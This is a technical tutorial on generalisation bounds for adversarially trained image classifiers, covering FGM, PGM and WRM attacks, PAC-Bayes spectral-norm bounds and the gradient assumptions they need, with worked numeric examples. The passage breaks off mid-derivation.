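# Generalisation bounds for adversarially trained models and their gradient assumptions

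## Adversarial training, its attacks and the generalisation gap

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack on every training image and trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. The network can then classify attacked training images almost perfectly, but it often does far worse on new images under the same attack. A generalisation bound caps the error on new data at the error on the training data plus a term that depends on the network and the number of training examples. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved such bounds for deep networks under three gradient-based attacks. Their proofs rely on assumptions about how those gradients behave.

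### The training objective and three attacks

Write $f_w$ for a network with weights $w$. It turns an input vector $x$ into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A loss $\ell(f_w(x),y)$, commonly the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the true class $y$ a probability near one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that average:

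$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that maximises the loss. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Size can be measured as Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) or as the largest change to any single coordinate ($\ell_\infty$). For a deep network the inner problem is non-convex and in general intractable, so people approximate its solution using the loss gradient $\nabla_x\ell$, which points in the input direction that increases the loss fastest.

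The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step. It replaces the loss by its linear approximation at $x$ and maximises that, which gives

$$\delta_{\mathrm{fgm}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2}\quad(\ell_2),\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{fgsm}}=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)\quad(\ell_\infty).$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the score for class 1 be $3x_1$ and the score for class 2 be $-4x_2$, and take the input $(0.6,\,-0.2)$ with true class 1. The scores are 1.8 and 0.8, so the model correctly predicts class 1, with a margin of $m=1$. For two classes the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, here 0.31, and its gradient with respect to the input is $-(3,4)/(1+e^{m})=(-0.81,\,-1.08)$. Dividing the gradient by its length, 1.34, gives the direction $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, FGM adds $(-0.15,\,-0.20)$ to the input, which moves it to $(0.45,\,-0.40)$.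 The scores are then 1.35 and 1.60, so the model predicts class 2, and the loss rises to 0.83.

The projected gradient method (PGM, also called PGD) repeats the step $r$ times with a smaller step size $\alpha$, computing a fresh gradient each time:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_k+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta_k),y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta_k),y)\|_2}\right).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any perturbation outside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ to the nearest point in the ball. Farnia and colleagues used 15 steps of size $2\varepsilon/15$ in their experiments. In the hand-worked example, PGM ends at the same point as FGM because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so recomputing it at each step usually finds a perturbation with a higher loss.

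Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) drops the fixed radius and charges for distance instead:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{wrm}}=\arg\max_\delta\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

(The name WRM comes from the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions, which is covered in a later section.) At the maximum the derivative is zero, so $\delta=\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)/\lambda$. WRM therefore moves each input a distance proportional to the length of the gradient at $x+\delta$. FGM ignores that length and moves every input the full $\varepsilon$, however flat the loss. With $\lambda=10$, WRM moves the example input by about 0.33, in the same direction as before.

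### Margin loss, and two kinds of error under attack

The cross-entropy is convenient for training, but the bounds count mistakes. They do so through the margin loss, the share of inputs whose true-class score does not exceed every other score by more than $\gamma$:

$$L_\gamma(f_w)=\Pr\Big(f_w(X)_Y\le\gamma+\max_{j\ne Y}f_w(X)_j\Big).$$

$L_0$ is the ordinary error rate, with ties counted as errors. A larger $\gamma$ is a stricter test. The unperturbed example above is classified correctly with a lead of 1, so it passes at $\gamma=0.5$ but fails at $\gamma=2$. In a typical bound, $L_0$ on new data is at most $L_\gamma$ on the training data plus a complexity term that shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. The margin makes it possible to perturb the network slightly in the proof without misclassifying any example that passes at $\gamma$.

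To bring in an attack $A$, replace $X$ by $X+\delta_A(X)$ throughout. At $\gamma=0$ the result is the attack-specific error, the error rate on inputs that one named attack has perturbed. Anyone with the network and some labelled data can compute it by running the attack and counting. The worst-case error is a different quantity:

$$\Pr\Big(\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }f_w(X+\delta)_Y\le\max_{j\ne Y}f_w(X+\delta)_j\Big).$$

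An attack that stays inside the ball can underestimate the robust error but not overestimate it, because it may fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists. With three or more classes, even an attack that perfectly maximises the loss can miss a misclassification. For example, one allowed perturbation might give class probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the true class first, while another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher loss, but only the second changes the prediction to a wrong class. This guarantee does not apply to WRM, which is not confined to a given radius. In the earlier example, WRM moved the input by 0.33, while the other two attacks were limited to 0.25.

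A good result against one attack can guarantee little about another. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, includes one trained on the most damaging of a batch of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this model kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGM but 0.0% under the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which maximises a different loss. A model trained on PGM itself was much more consistent, with 49.46% under PGM, 49.18% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 46.34% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of several strong attacks. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, treat AutoAttack as a reliable estimate of worst-case robustness, and it is a good one in practice, though still optimistic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025)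 concludes more generally that training with heuristic attacks undermines confidence whenever the attack at test time differs. The bounds for FGM, PGM and WRM have the same limit, because they concern attack-specific error, with the same attack on both sides of the inequality.

### The gap, and what "with probability 1 − η" means

The robust generalisation gap is the error under attack on new data minus the error under attack on the training data. One can define it for either kind of error. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it for the worst-case loss, the supremum of the loss over the ball around each input. In experiments, a held-out test set stands in for the new data.

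Bounds on the gap are stated to hold "with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training set". If many training sets of size $n$ were drawn from the same source, then with $\eta=0.01$ the inequality would fail for at most one in a hundred of them on average, and nobody can tell from the data in hand whether theirs is one of these. For the other training sets, the inequality holds for every network in the class at once. This uniformity is the most important part of the guarantee, because the network is chosen using the training data.

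For a single network fixed before the data are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average strays from its mean) bounds the gap by $\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\eta=0.01$, that is 0.7 percentage points, with or without an attack. Gaps of tens of points are therefore too large to be sampling luck. They arise because training searches an enormous class of networks for weights that suit these particular examples, and the complexity term in a generalisation bound accounts for that search.

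### How large the gap is

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues gave early evidence of the gap in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Farnia and colleagues report that this paper measured a wide gap after PGM training and proved, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, lower bounds on the number of examples that robust learning needs. *Robust Alignment* (2026) states that robust learning in such a Gaussian model needs more examples by a factor of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Farnia and colleagues also found a wide gap when they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy on the training set and 79% on the test set, while PGM training gave 99% and 50% under attack. On the much easier handwritten digits of MNIST, PGM training of a small network gave 99% and 97% under attack,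 so adversarial training does not always produce a large gap. They also trained AlexNet on random labels, which no network can predict on new images better than by guessing, and adversarial training fitted these only slightly more slowly than ordinary training did. A network can therefore reach high accuracy under attack on its training set without learning anything that applies to new images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described what is now called robust overfitting. During adversarial training, often just after the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy under attack peaks on the test set and begins to fall, while it keeps rising on the training set. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is severe at larger perturbation sizes and much weaker at $\varepsilon=2/255$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. *Toward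 Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best checkpoint with the last one and examines the test images that lost their robustness in between. The network still classifies these images correctly when they are unperturbed, but its accuracy on them collapses as the attack grows stronger, so the extra training shrinks their margin. Because the training error improves while the test error gets worse, a useful bound cannot rely on training error alone and needs a complexity term that grows over the same stretch of training.

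Recent networks have not closed the gap. The table gives the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report under 20-step PGM attacks, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with PGM perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Each training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and the reported gap.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
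|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 | 53.88 | 46.57 | 7.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 74.48 | 49.46 | 25.02 |
| DeiT-Small | 22 | 84.99 | 43.74 | 41.25 |
| ViT-Base | 86 | 80.52 | 44.70 | 35.82 |
| ViT-Large | 307 | 96.79 | 45.24 | 51.55 |

Test accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so nearly all the difference in the gap comes from how well each network fits its training set under attack. The networks differ in more than size, because the transformers, DeiT and ViT, started from pre-trained weights and the ResNet did not. The training method also affects the gap. On ResNet-18, adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images, cut the gap to 8.44 points. Test accuracy rose by less than five points, to 54.08%, and the rest of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training set.

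Luo and colleagues found smaller gaps for eight training methods on a wide residual network under 10-step PGM: 2.86 to 10.36 points on CIFAR-10, 3.12 to 15.67 on CIFAR-100 and 8.72 to 19.72 on ImageNet. They ran the experiments themselves, and the method with the smallest gap on each dataset is the one they propose. Despite its small gap, that method at its best still misclassifies 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack.

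### Two assumptions about the gradient

Every proof uses two standard measures of stretching, the Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm. A function has Lipschitz constant $C$ if moving its input by a distance $t$ never moves its output by more than $Ct$. For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest such constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The matrix for the two-dimensional example, with 3 and −4 on its diagonal, stretches the first axis by a factor of 3 and the second by 4, so its spectral norm is 4. When the activation functions between layers have Lipschitz constant 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

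A bound under attack has to control both the network's output and the perturbed input, because the perturbed input also changes with the weights. For FGM and PGM, Farnia and colleagues assume that the loss gradient has length at least some $\kappa>0$ at every point within $\varepsilon$ of any possible input, for every label and every network in the class. They need this assumption because both attacks divide the gradient by its length. Where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction, and the perturbed input then jumps from one side of the ball to the other. In the example, the gradient's length is $5/(1+e^m)$, which is 1.34 at the chosen input and falls towards zero as the lead $m$ grows.

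The WRM bound instead requires the gradient to change slowly as the input moves. An upper bound on the gradient's Lipschitz constant, computed from the spectral norms, must be below $\lambda$ by a fixed fraction. The distance penalty then curves more sharply than the loss, so the attack's objective has a single peak, and a small change in the weights moves that peak only slightly. In the example, the true constant is 6.25, which is below $\lambda=10$. The WRM bound needs no lower limit on the gradient, because the attack barely moves an input where the loss is flat.

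## How random weight noise yields a bound when there is no attack

The adversarial bounds extend an earlier bound for unperturbed data. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proved that bound by adding random noise to the weights of a trained network. If the noise barely changes the network's outputs, only the first few digits of each weight matter, and those digits can hold only a limited amount of information about the peculiarities of one training set. The proof makes this idea precise and uses the norms of the weight matrices to express how much noise the network can tolerate.

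The network has $d$ layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$, no layer is wider than $h$, and no input is longer than $B$. It computes

$$f_w(x)=W_d\,\phi\big(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Write $\|W_i\|_2$ for the spectral norm of a layer and $\|W_i\|_F$ for its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

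One example network will serve throughout. It has 5 layers of width 100, every spectral norm is 1, and every squared Frobenius norm is 10. The margin is $\gamma=1$, there are $n=50{,}000$ training examples, and $B=48.8$. That value of $B$ is the average length of a CIFAR-10 input in the experiments of Farnia and colleagues, who set their attack size of 2.44 at 5% of it. (Strictly, $B$ has to cover the longest input.)

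### The PAC-Bayes inequality

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a network with random weights. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing any data, fix a probability distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior. After training, take a second distribution $Q$, here the distribution of $w+u$, where $w$ is the trained weight vector and $u$ is random noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL(Q\|P)$, the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, measures how far $Q$ lies from $P$. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training set, every $Q$ satisfies

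$$\mathbb E_u\big[L_0(f_{w+u})\big]\le \mathbb E_u\big[\hat L_0(f_{w+u})\big]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(KL(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\eta}\big)}{n-1}},$$

where the hat marks an error rate on the training set.

To prove the inequality, let $\Delta$ be the error on new data minus the error on the training set, for one network fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, large values of $\Delta$ are so rare that the average of $e^{2(n-1)\Delta^2}$ over training sets is at most $2n$. The same limit holds after also averaging over networks from $P$, because $P$ does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\eta$ times its mean with probability at most $\eta$), the average of $e^{2(n-1)\Delta^2}$ over $P$ is therefore at most $2n/\eta$ for all but a fraction $\eta$ of training sets.

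The remaining step passes from $P$ to $Q$. Any function $g$ satisfies $\mathbb E_Q[g]\le KL(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^g]$. Setting $g=2(n-1)\Delta^2$ and taking a square root gives the PAC-Bayes inequality, with a constant four times smaller than the one Neyshabur and colleagues quote. This step holds for all $Q$ at once, so $Q$ may depend on the training data, but $P$ may not, which causes some trouble later in the proof.

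### From the noisy network back to the trained one

Nobody deploys the noisy network, so the proof has to return to the single network $f_w$. The margin makes this possible. Suppose that with probability at least 1/2 the noise moves no output score by as much as $\gamma/4$, whatever the input:

$$\Pr_u\Big[\max_{x}\big|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\big|_\infty<\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\Big]\ge\tfrac12 .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training set,

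$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{KL(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\eta}}{n-1}} .$$

To prove this lemma, we discard every noise vector that moves some score by $\gamma/4$ or more, and call the distribution of the remaining networks $\tilde Q$. In each of these networks, the difference between any two scores is within $\gamma/2$ of its value in $f_w$. If $f_w$ misclassifies a new input, the true class has no lead in $f_w$, so its lead in the noisy network is below $\gamma/2$. Hence $L_0(f_w)\le L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})$ for every $\tilde w$ from $\tilde Q$. Similarly, a training example with a lead of at most $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network has a lead below $\gamma$ in $f_w$, so $\hat L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)$. The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so we can apply it to $L_{\gamma/2}$ and combine the result with these two inequalities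 to relate $L_0(f_w)$ to $\hat L_\gamma(f_w)$.

Discarding noise vectors loosens the bound only slightly. If a share $Z$ of them is kept, the divergence of $\tilde Q$ from $P$ is at most $(KL(w+u\|P)+1)/Z$. Since $Z\ge 1/2$, this is at most $2KL(w+u\|P)+2$. The doubling changes the factor $2\sqrt2$ in the bound to 4, and the added 2 accounts for the change from $2n$ to $6n$ inside the logarithm.

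Nothing so far uses the fact that $f_w$ is a neural network. What remains is to find how much noise its scores can take.

### How far weight noise moves the output

Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$, and suppose that it is small compared with the layer itself, $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$. Neyshabur and colleagues show that for every input of length at most $B$

$$\big|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\big|_2\le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

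The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Let $\Delta_i$ now stand for the distance between the outputs of layer $i$ with and without noise. Two things contribute to $\Delta_{i+1}$. The noisy layer stretches the discrepancy that it receives, by at most $\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2$, and its own noise acts on the clean signal, whose length is at most $B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2$. The activation makes neither contribution larger, since it has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero. So

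$$\Delta_{i+1}\le\big(\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\big)\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\,B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2 .$$

It helps to measure the discrepancy relative to the largest possible signal. With $r_i=\Delta_i/(B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2)$ the inequality becomes

$$r_{i+1}\le\Big(1+\frac1d\Big)r_i+\frac{\|U_{i+1}\|_2}{\|W_{i+1}\|_2}.$$

The discrepancy starts at zero. Each layer inflates the discrepancy from earlier layers by a factor of at most $1+1/d$ and adds its own relative noise. Over $d$ layers, the total inflation is at most $(1+1/d)^d\le e$, which completes the proof.

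For the example network, the right-hand side is about 133 times the sum of the five noise norms. To keep every score within $\gamma/4=0.25$ of its original value, that sum must stay below 0.0019, so each layer of norm 1 can take noise of norm about 0.0004.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) presents the same inequality as a limit on the network's sharpness, or how quickly its behaviour changes as the weights change. Both sides of the comparison use the same input $x$, whereas an attacked input would change with the weights.

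### Choosing the noise, and how Φ arises

The prior and the noise are both Gaussian, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. The log-ratio of the densities of $Q$ and $P$ at $w+u$ is then $(2w\cdot u+|w|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. Averaging over $u$ removes the first term, which leaves

$$KL(w+u\,\|\,P)=\frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_F^2 .$$

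More noise means a smaller divergence and a better bound, so the proof takes the largest $\sigma$ that still satisfies the $\gamma/4$ condition.

Using one $\sigma$ for all layers works well when the layers have equal spectral norms, and a ReLU network can be rescaled so that they do. ReLU satisfies $\phi(ct)=c\,\phi(t)$ for every $c>0$, so multiplying one layer by $c$ and dividing another by $c$ leaves every output unchanged. We can therefore set every spectral norm to the geometric mean of the original norms, $\beta=(\prod_i\|W_i\|_2)^{1/d}$, without changing the margin loss, the product of the spectral norms, or any ratio $\|W_i\|_F/\|W_i\|_2$.

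The next ingredient is the spectral norm of a random matrix. Joel Tropp's *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) supplies the inequality that Neyshabur and colleagues use,

$$\Pr\big[\|U_i\|_2>t\big]\le 2h\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)} .$$

At $t=\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$ the right-hand side is $1/(2d)$, so the chance that the noise norm exceeds $t$ in any of the $d$ layers is at most 1/2, as the lemma requires. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) covers rectangular matrices, for which $h$ must be at least the larger of the two dimensions. Strictly, then, $h$ must also be at least the number of input coordinates.

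Substituting $t$ into the layer-by-layer inequality gives a noise level of

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,d\,B\,\tilde\beta^{\,d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}},$$

where $\tilde\beta$ is an approximation to $\beta$ and 42 is $4\sqrt2\,e^2$ rounded up. One factor $e$ comes from the layer-by-layer inequality, and the other pays for the approximation. In the example, $\sigma$ is about $3.5\times10^{-6}$. A typical weight in a 100-by-100 layer of that network has size 0.03, roughly nine thousand times the noise.

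Insert this $\sigma$ into the divergence. Up to a constant, and with $\tilde\beta$ close to $\beta$, the result is

$$\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)}{\gamma^2}\;\beta^{2d-2}\sum_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_F^2 .$$

Since every layer has spectral norm $\beta$, the part that depends on the weights equals

$$\beta^{2d}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_F}{\beta}\Big)^2=\Big(\prod_{j}\|W_j\|_2\Big)^2\,\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_F}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^2=\Phi(f_w),$$

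the spectral complexity. Its product comes from the $\gamma/4$ condition, because a network that stretches its inputs more can take less noise. Its sum comes from the distance between the trained weights and the prior's centre at zero.

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) interpret the product as the network's overall sensitivity to its input and each ratio in the sum as an indication of how concentrated a weight matrix is. A ratio of 1 means the matrix stretches a single direction and sends all others to zero, while a ratio of $h$ means it stretches all $h$ directions equally. The two-dimensional example with 3 and −4 on its diagonal has a ratio of 25/16. In the 5-layer example each ratio is 10, so $\Phi=50$.

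### The grid over β

The formula for $\sigma$ uses $\tilde\beta$ instead of the trained network's own $\beta$ because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prior $P$, which cannot depend on the training data. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore fix a list of values $\tilde\beta$ in advance, with one prior for each. If the list has $N$ entries, they let each bound fail with probability at most $\eta/N$, so all $N$ hold together with probability at least $1-\eta$. After training, they use the entry within $\beta/d$ of the actual $\beta$, which keeps $\tilde\beta^{\,d-1}$ within a factor $e$ of $\beta^{d-1}$.

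A finite list suffices because the theorem is trivial for extreme values of $\beta$. If $\beta^d<\gamma/(2B)$, no score exceeds $\gamma/2$ in size, so no training example can have a lead above $\gamma$ and $\hat L_\gamma$ is already 1. If $\beta^d>\gamma\sqrt n/(2B)$, the square-root term exceeds 1. At most $d\,n^{1/(2d)}$ entries cover the range in between, which is 15 for the example. (The lower end of the range also ensures that the noise meets the condition $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$.) The list adds only $\ln N$ to the numerator, and the result is

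$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(f_w)+\ln\frac{dn}{\eta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

This method is still in use. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) equalises the spectral norms and limits the Gaussian noise in the same way.

### Smooth activations and the factor M

Farnia and colleagues cannot use ReLU in their adversarial proofs, because those proofs limit how fast the loss gradient changes, and the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They assume a smooth activation instead, such as tanh or ELU (a smoothed version of ReLU). The layer-by-layer inequality still holds, since it needs only a Lipschitz constant of 1 and $\phi(0)=0$. The rescaling step fails, because balancing the layers of a smooth network changes its outputs and errors. For example, in a network with one number per layer, $v\,\phi(wx)$,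 and the input $x=1$, the weights $w=1,\ v=1$ and the weights $w=2,\ v=\tfrac12$ both give an output of 1 with ReLU, but they give 0.76 and 0.48 with tanh.

The layers therefore keep their unequal norms, and a single noise level would suit them badly, since noise that barely changes a layer of norm 10 can swamp a layer of norm 0.1. Farnia and colleagues give each layer noise in proportion to its spectral norm. The relative noise is then equal across layers, and the calculation gives the same $\Phi$. (Their constant is 30 rather than 42, apparently because they dropped a factor of $\sqrt2$, but this does not affect the order of the bound.) The prior now depends on $d$ norms rather than one, however, so the proof needs a grid with an entry for every combination of them.

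That grid is finite only if the norms have a limited range. Hence the additional assumption that every layer satisfies

$$\frac1M\le\frac{\|W_i\|_2}{\beta}\le M$$

for some constant $M$ chosen in advance. Steps of relative size $1/d$ cover this range with at most $2(d+1)\ln M$ values per layer. The number of combinations is of order $(d\ln M)^d$, and its logarithm enters the bound, which has $d\ln(dn\ln M/\eta)$ where the ReLU version has $\ln(dn/\eta)$.

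This is a mild assumption. In the example, raising $M$ from ten to a million adds about 9 to a numerator of nearly two billion, so anyone who doubts a particular $M$ can choose a far larger one and barely loosen the bound. The same is not true of the assumptions about gradients.

### The size of the bound for the example network

For the example network, $B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\Phi$ is about $1.85\times10^9$. Dividing by $\gamma^2n=50{,}000$ and taking the square root gives 192. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about how often the network errs. Including the 42 in $\sigma$ and the 4 in the lemma raises the value to about 25,000. Even without these constants, the square root would not fall below 1 until the training set had 1.85 billion images. The example also uses a small $h$, and setting it to 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, would raise 192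 to about 1,300. For trained networks, *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) reports values above $10^9$ on CIFAR-10.

The bound is loose because the proof replaces measured quantities with norms, not because it uses PAC-Bayes. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained far tighter bounds, below 1, by evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound numerically. The layer-by-layer inequality covers the worst case, in which the input has maximal length, every layer stretches it as much as it can, and the noise in each layer pushes the output in the worst direction.

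Even a bound based on counting weights is smaller for this example. This classical bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many points a class of functions can label in every possible way, and has $d^2h^2$ in the numerator, ignoring logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues compare the two bounds in the case most favourable to theirs, where $B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$ is about as large as $\gamma$. Their bound is then smaller if the ratio $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2$ is well below $h/d$. The example has a ratio of 10 and an $h/d$ of 20, so it would narrowly meet this condition, but its $B/\gamma$ is 48.8, which makes the VC bound smaller. They also note that a revised bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, with a different proof, is always at least as good as theirs.

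Yi and colleagues blame the proof's use of equal noise for every weight, regardless of how sensitive the output is to that weight, and its use of the tail bound on the spectral norm. They use less noise in directions where the output is more sensitive, and work with the length of a vector instead of the norm of a matrix. If only $K$ directions per layer affect the output, where $K$ is the number of classes, then $K$ replaces $h\ln(dh)$. Without such structure, their fallback replaces $h\ln(dh)$ with $h^2$, which is larger. The table applies these formulas to the example with $K=10$, leaving out constants.

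| Bound | Numerator under the root | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting weights (VC dimension) | $d^2h^2$ | 2.2 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | $B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi/\gamma^2$ | 192 |
| Yi and colleagues, $K$ directions per layer | $B^2d^2K\,\Phi/\gamma^2$ | 24 |
| Yi and colleagues, no special structure | $B^2d^2h^2\,\Phi/\gamma^2$ | 772 |

None of these values is below 1, so any use the norm-based bounds have must come from showing how the square-root term depends on the number of examples and on quantities that training can change. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the term. Doubling all five spectral norms at a fixed margin multiplies it by 32, and if every norm stays near 1, the product of the norms no longer grows exponentially with depth. Multiplying the last layer by a constant scales $\gamma$ and $\sqrt\Phi$ equally, so only their ratio matters, and a large margin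 alone does not make the term small.

It takes experiments to find out whether the real gap follows the form of the bound. An upper limit of 192 is compatible with a gap of zero or fifty points, and a network with a smaller bound than another can still have a larger gap.

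## Gradient attacks: where the lower bound on the gradient enters

The layer-by-layer inequality is not enough under attack, because the trained network and its noisy copy receive different inputs. Farnia and colleagues keep the rest of the PAC-Bayes argument and use the lower bound $\kappa$ on the gradient to limit how much weight noise can change the adversarial perturbation.

### Splitting the change in the output

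Each noisy copy of the trained network must be evaluated on images perturbed by an attack on that copy. The proof of the PAC-Bayes inequality averages over a prior that does not depend on the data, and it requires each network's error on an example to depend only on that network and that example. If all the copies were shown the same images, perturbed by an attack on the trained network, their errors would depend on the trained weights and therefore on the whole training set.

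Let $\delta$ be the perturbation that the attack computes for the trained network $f_w$, and $\delta'$ the one it computes for the noisy network $f_{w+u}$. Adding and subtracting $f_w(x+\delta')$ splits the change in the output into two parts:

$$f_{w+u}(x+\delta')-f_w(x+\delta)=\underbrace{f_{w+u}(x+\delta')-f_w(x+\delta')}_{\text{weight part}}+\underbrace{f_w(x+\delta')-f_w(x+\delta)}_{\text{attack part}} .$$

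In the weight part, both networks see the same input, whose length is at most $B+\varepsilon$. The layer-by-layer inequality applies with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. In the attack part, one network sees two inputs, and it can stretch the distance between them by at most the product of its spectral norms. Write $p_i=\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2$ for the most that the first $i$ layers can stretch a vector, and $\rho_i=\|U_i\|_2/\|W_i\|_2$ for the relative noise in layer $i$. Then

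$$\big\|f_{w+u}(x+\delta')-f_w(x+\delta)\big\|_2\le e(B+\varepsilon)\,p_d\sum_{i=1}^d\rho_i+p_d\,\|\delta'-\delta\|_2 .$$

Neither perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$, so $\|\delta'-\delta\|_2$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. The proof needs a limit that goes to zero with the noise, but $2\varepsilon$ is fixed. In the example network (five layers of spectral norm 1, with $\varepsilon=2.44$), it would let the outputs move by 4.88, while the margin lemma allows only $\gamma/4=0.25$. Xiao and colleagues call the combined change the "robust weight perturbation" and describe it as the main challenge in extending the bound to attacks.

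### How far noise moves the gradient

Both attacks start from the gradient, so the next step is to find how much noise can change it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x\ell=W_1^\top D_1W_2^\top D_2\cdots D_{d-1}W_d^\top q ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_i$ holds the slopes of the activation functions in layer $i$ and $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. When the activation and the loss both have Lipschitz constant 1, no $D_i$ lengthens a vector and $q$ has length at most 1.

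Noise changes this product in three ways. It alters the matrices themselves, each by a relative amount $\rho_i$. It also shifts the numbers that enter each activation, and so changes the slopes. The layer-by-layer inequality limits the shift in layer $i$ to $e\|x\|_2\,p_i\sum_{j\le i}\rho_j$, and if the slope has Lipschitz constant 1, it changes by no more than that. Finally, the scores move, which changes $q$. If the gradient of the loss also has Lipschitz constant 1, the same limit covers $q$, with $i=d$. The remaining factors in the product stretch each of these changes by at most $p_d$, apart from constants. Altogether, for noise with $\rho_i\le1/d$ in every layer, the gradient moves by at most

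$$G=e^2p_d\sum_{i=1}^d\Big[\rho_i+\|x\|_2\,p_i\sum_{j\le i}\rho_j\Big].$$

A similar calculation gives $L$, the upper bound on the gradient's Lipschitz constant. Keep the weights fixed and move the input a distance $t$. The matrices stay as they are, the numbers entering the activations of layer $i$ move by at most $p_it$, and the scores move by at most $p_dt$. The resulting changes in the slopes and in $q$ add up to at most $Lt$, where

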